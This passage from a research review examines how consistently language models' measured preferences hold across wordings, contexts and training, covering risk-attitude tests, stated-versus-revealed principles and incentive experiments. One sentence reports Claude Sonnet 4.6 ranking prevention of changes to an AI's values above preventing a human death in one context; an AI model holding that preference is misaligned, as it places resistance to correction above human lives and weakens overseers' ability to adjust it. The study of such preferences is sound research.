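Before estimating the parameters, Buchanan and Foster tested whether the choices were consistent enough to describe with a utility function. Each test has a top score of 1.

| Test | What the model must do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the listed letters | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical assets equal probability | 0.00 to 0.84 |
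| Monotonicity | Favour an asset with a higher return and lower risk | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | Favour A over C if it favours A over B and B over C | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as an asset gradually improves | 1.00 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the odds of A against B when a worse third asset joins the menu | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models differed most on reflexivity and independence. None of them reasoned before answering.

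| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence | κ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
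| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of the assets is fairly stable, but the strength of its preferences depends on the presentation. An independence score of 0.92 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.12 to a factor of about 15. A change by a factor of 15 could reverse a choice if the odds were two to one, but would rarely do so if they were a thousand to one.

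These scores partly measure decisiveness, so they are a poor guide to which model is more consistent. Llama 3.1 8B has the best independence score but also the lowest κ, which means its preferences are weak and an extra option has little to disturb. When Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of this model towards the same β but with κ set to 1, 2 and 4, the independence scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50 respectively.

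They also argue that the reflexivity failures have no economic consequence, since it doesn't matter which of two identical assets a model picks. But the same bias affects choices between different assets that are close in value, and those choices reveal the most about a preference. They tested the seven open-weight models on pairs of menus with the assets swapped, and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened when one asset was clearly better, but it happened in 14% of pairs when one asset had more return and more risk, and in 42% when the two were about equally good.

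### The same menus in three wordings

Buchanan and Foster also gave the open-weight models two other versions of the same menus. One used a compact table-like layout, and the other replaced some words with neutral synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". The table shows the estimated β.

| Model | Main wording | Compact layout | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
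| Qwen3-8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |

Gemma 4's risk aversion persisted after both changes. A change in layout moved Llama 3.1 8B from the second most risk-averse of the seven models to almost risk neutral. The standard errors of those two estimates were only 0.0004 and 0.0001, so a researcher who tested either wording alone would have reported a precise result. Every model passed the monotonicity test in all three wordings, and transitivity never fell below about 0.89. A model can therefore be consistent within each wording even if its attitude to risk changes between them.

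Some choices would change as a result. An asset with an 8% return and a 20% standard deviation is as good as one with a 12% return and a 30% standard deviation when β is about 0.007. Ministral 3 should favour the safer asset in the main wording and the riskier one in the other two. On the earlier menu, where the options are equally good when β is 0.017, it should favour B in all three wordings.

When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to reason first, the position bias grew in all four and changed direction in one. The estimates cover only choices between assets described by return and standard deviation, which don't fully specify a lottery.

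Ford and colleagues found a similar gap between which option is preferred and how strongly in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They described a person's tastes in flights, apartments or hotels and asked the models to put dollar values on that person's preferences in two ways. Suppose flight A costs $300 and flight B costs $360, and the model says the person would pay up to $400 for A and $430 for B. She would then be $100 better off with A and $70 better off with B, so B would have to be $30 cheaper to be as good as A. If the model answers $50 when asked directly how much cheaper B would have to be, A is the better flight by both methods, but the two amounts differ by $20.

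Depending on the model, the two methods gave significantly different amounts in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, but produced clear preferences for opposite offers in only 2% to 12.5%. Wording can therefore change a dollar estimate much more often than the preferred option, although these were judgments about someone else's preferences.

### Stated principles and actual choices

Researchers sometimes try to check a revealed preference against a stated one. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions about matters such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas. They used ten paraphrases of each question to estimate how often a model endorsed a principle, and then gave it specific choices to see how often it followed that principle. Their simplest measure of deviation is

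D = |P(principle in the specific choices) − P(principle in the general question)|

The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the six questions about risk, the averages were 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini. On one of these questions, GPT-4.1 scored 1.00, meaning that it always endorsed one principle and always chose according to the other.

Part of the average could be noise, because D can't be negative. A model that answered at random would get an average D of about 0.2 from ten general answers and five specific ones, even though its two probabilities were equal. The specific questions also added facts. One general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one of the specific versions, a car could avoid five pedestrians only by hitting two other people. Someone might accept the first trade and reject the second without contradicting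 themselves.

A mismatch between the principle a model states and the choice it makes is a good reason not to use the model's description of itself as a substitute for its choices, or as a way to decide which of two wordings gives the truer result. The mismatch alone doesn't show that the model's preference changes with the wording.

### Paraphrases and deployment contexts

Paraphrasing may be too mild a test. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare pairs of countries on six traits, such as life expectancy and how interesting their cultures are. Some prompts contained only the question. In others, the model had to answer it while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

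For Llama 3.3 70B, paraphrasing produced significant changes in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%). Changing the deployment context produced them in 22 of 60 (37%), the same rate as across all five models. Changing the temperature produced them in 5% of comparisons, about the rate expected by chance at the usual significance level. A preference that survives ten paraphrases may therefore still change when the model is deployed for a different task.

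A second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including sums of money, lives saved and changes to an AI system. The overall ranking barely depended on the context, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Even so, about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. In the school essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of them in the neutral, news and Reddit contexts.

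The exchange rates between outcomes moved more. For the median pair, the highest rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest. That figure probably overstates the effect somewhat, since the highest of five noisy estimates will exceed the lowest even if the underlying rate is the same. The models may also have been predicting what a Reddit user or a pupil would write, rather than changing their own preferences. Trhlik and colleagues leave this open. The distinction matters less to someone who will use the model to write Reddit posts than to someone who wants to know what the model itself prefers.

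### Preferences that don't work as incentives

Choices may also fail to predict what a model does outside a choice task. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between outcomes such as political policies and saving the lives of people from different countries. The utilities they fitted to these outcomes correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting.

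The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. A panel of language models compared the two entries without seeing the prompts. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

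The models had room to improve, because entries written after an explicit appeal to try hard won 77% of comparisons. The appeal made a significant difference in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. The stated outcome could also matter, since entries written to fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no stated outcome.

A human translator might also do equally good work for a charity she loves and one she tolerates, out of professional habit, so the experiment doesn't show that the fitted preferences are meaningless. But 94% accuracy on new choices in the same format shows only that the model chooses consistently in that format. Researchers who want to predict a model's effort, or how it behaves over a long task, have to measure those separately.

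### Three ways to read a failed test

Even if the drop from 80% to 55% holds across many contract texts, researchers could disagree about what it means for the model's preference.

They might conclude that the original wording contaminated the measurement and that 55% is closer to the truth. An examiner who learns that a student has seen the answers discards the result and sets a new exam instead of averaging the two marks. Similarly, a model that repeats a published answer isn't weighing the payoffs. The best evidence for this view is errors that no preference could explain. In Ong's experiment, for example, GPT-4o replaced the prison sentences in the prompt with those of the textbook game.

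The evidence of contamination is much weaker for lotteries and assets. Buchanan and Foster used an algorithm to pick their menus from a grid of returns and standard deviations. None of these menus is a well-known problem, yet changing the layout altered Llama 3.1 8B's estimated risk aversion about sixtyfold. A measured preference can therefore change greatly even when there is no familiar problem for the model to recognise. Before discarding the original result, a researcher should show that recognition fell and that putting the problem's name back into the new wording restores the old choice.

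Others would say that each figure is correct for its own wording. On this view, a model has no preference about risk until a prompt gives it a situation, so neither wording distorts an underlying preference. Someone who plans to use the model for loan decisions should measure its choices in realistic loan prompts and can ignore its choices in Kahneman and Tversky's gambles. Trhlik and colleagues' results support this view, because their plain prompt didn't behave like a neutral baseline. All five models favoured richer countries more in that prompt than on average across contexts.

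Mikaelson and colleagues found something similar with investments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were close to risk neutral in most of the realistic scenarios but became strongly risk averse when they managed a pension fund for teachers. They had to choose between a certain return of 5.5% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2%. The scenario added a ten-year horizon and retirees who depended on the money, so caution was a reasonable response to new facts. This caution would have been hard to predict from choices about tokens.

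This view can be used to excuse preferences that make no sense for any intended use, such as preferring whichever loan is listed first. Accepting it also means giving up on predicting choices in new settings, even though some results carry over. The models in Trhlik and colleagues' study ranked the 50 outcomes in nearly the same order in every context, and all the models in Buchanan and Foster's study favoured the clearly better asset in every wording.

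The remaining view is that recognition is a competence, so 80% is the better figure. A doctor who recognises a disease from a few symptoms is using her training, and nobody would ask her to diagnose the patient without it. Likewise, a model that recognises the structure of a decision and applies the right rule is doing what an expert does. The contract wording may have obscured that structure.

Mikaelson and colleagues have evidence that models become more stable as they get better at applying a rule. They estimated certainty equivalents for the gamble with an expected value of 10 tokens, on a scale where a risk-neutral model scores about 9.5. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 9.29 and GPT-5.6 9.49, and the newer models' answers depended less on how the question was asked. Older models were also closer to risk neutral when they could see all the sure amounts at once or reason before answering,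 both of which make the calculation easier. Tak and colleagues likewise found that models from several families complied better with four axioms of rational choice when they reasoned first.

Models can choose consistently across rewordings even when they don't follow expected value. In scenarios where a bad result had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, models were cautious, but rewording changed their certainty equivalents by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. In comparable scenarios with no stated consequence, it changed them by 0.15 to 0.24. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that choices are stable when the situation points to a single decision rule.

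An expert also has to notice when a rule doesn't apply, so altered problems are a good test of this view. Models that defect in the last round when defecting only loses points fail that test. Another difficulty is that moderate risk aversion satisfies the axioms as well as maximising expected value does. A model that calculates expected value in every wording follows a stable procedure, but that procedure may not reflect the attitude to risk its user wants.

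Even that procedure has limits, because a model's choices can also change with the size of the stakes, whom it is choosing for, and the emotion it is told to feel. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral about gambles worth $10 on average, but it gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid risk when they were worth $10 million. Claude Opus 5 valued the token gamble at 9.1 tokens when choosing for itself and at 8.0 when choosing for a person. Tak and colleagues' Qwen3 model, which otherwise followed expected value, almost never gambled when the prompt told it to feel fear.

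### Training a model to choose consistently

Developers can also try to train a preference that survives rewording. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two values of β. For each menu, they calculated the logit gap that the target preference implied and adjusted the model's weights to bring its actual gap closer to that value. They also penalised the model for favouring a position or changing its odds when a worse option appeared. On new menus, a target of 0.0001 produced an estimate of 0.000087, and a target of 0.0045 produced 0.00456. The errors are tiny, but both targets lie slightly outside the 95% intervals, not inside them as Buchanan and Foster say. Reflexivity rose from 0.84 to about 0.99. The new menus used the main wording, so the test doesn't show whether the trained preference would survive a change of layout.

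Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested unseen wordings directly. They first asked six small models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, and then asked for a decision. Acting when the event won't happen has a cost c₁, and failing to act when it will happen has a cost c₂. The expected cost is lowest if the model acts whenever its probability is at least

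c₁/(c₁ + c₂)

If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the model should offer support whenever its estimate of the dropout risk is at least 9.1%.

The researchers described each decision in eight ways, including as insurance, a bet, a trade and a choice between a certain and an uncertain payment. Before training, when the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. The researchers then trained each model to keep its original probability and apply the rule, leaving out two of the eight descriptions each time.

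Training the models to answer directly reduced these errors in all of them, including on descriptions they hadn't seen. But the benefit was smaller when the training left out a whole class of descriptions, such as both betting and trading. Between 16% and 43% of decisions in the unseen class still contradicted the stated probability. The models did much better on new subjects. For five of the six models, the error rate was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar subjects.

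Training the models to write out the calculation worked best on familiar descriptions, where three of the larger models erred in fewer than 2% of cases. But on unseen classes, three models did worse than their untrained versions did when simply asked to reason. They had become better at doing the calculation than at recognising when a new description called for it.

Yamin and colleagues' prompts state the cost of each mistake, so there is a correct decision for any given probability. When a prompt offers a sure payment or a gamble, the right choice depends on how much risk is acceptable, which the prompt doesn't specify. A developer who trains a model to make these choices consistently must first choose an attitude to risk. Tests of the trained model then measure how well it learned that attitude, not the preference it had before training.
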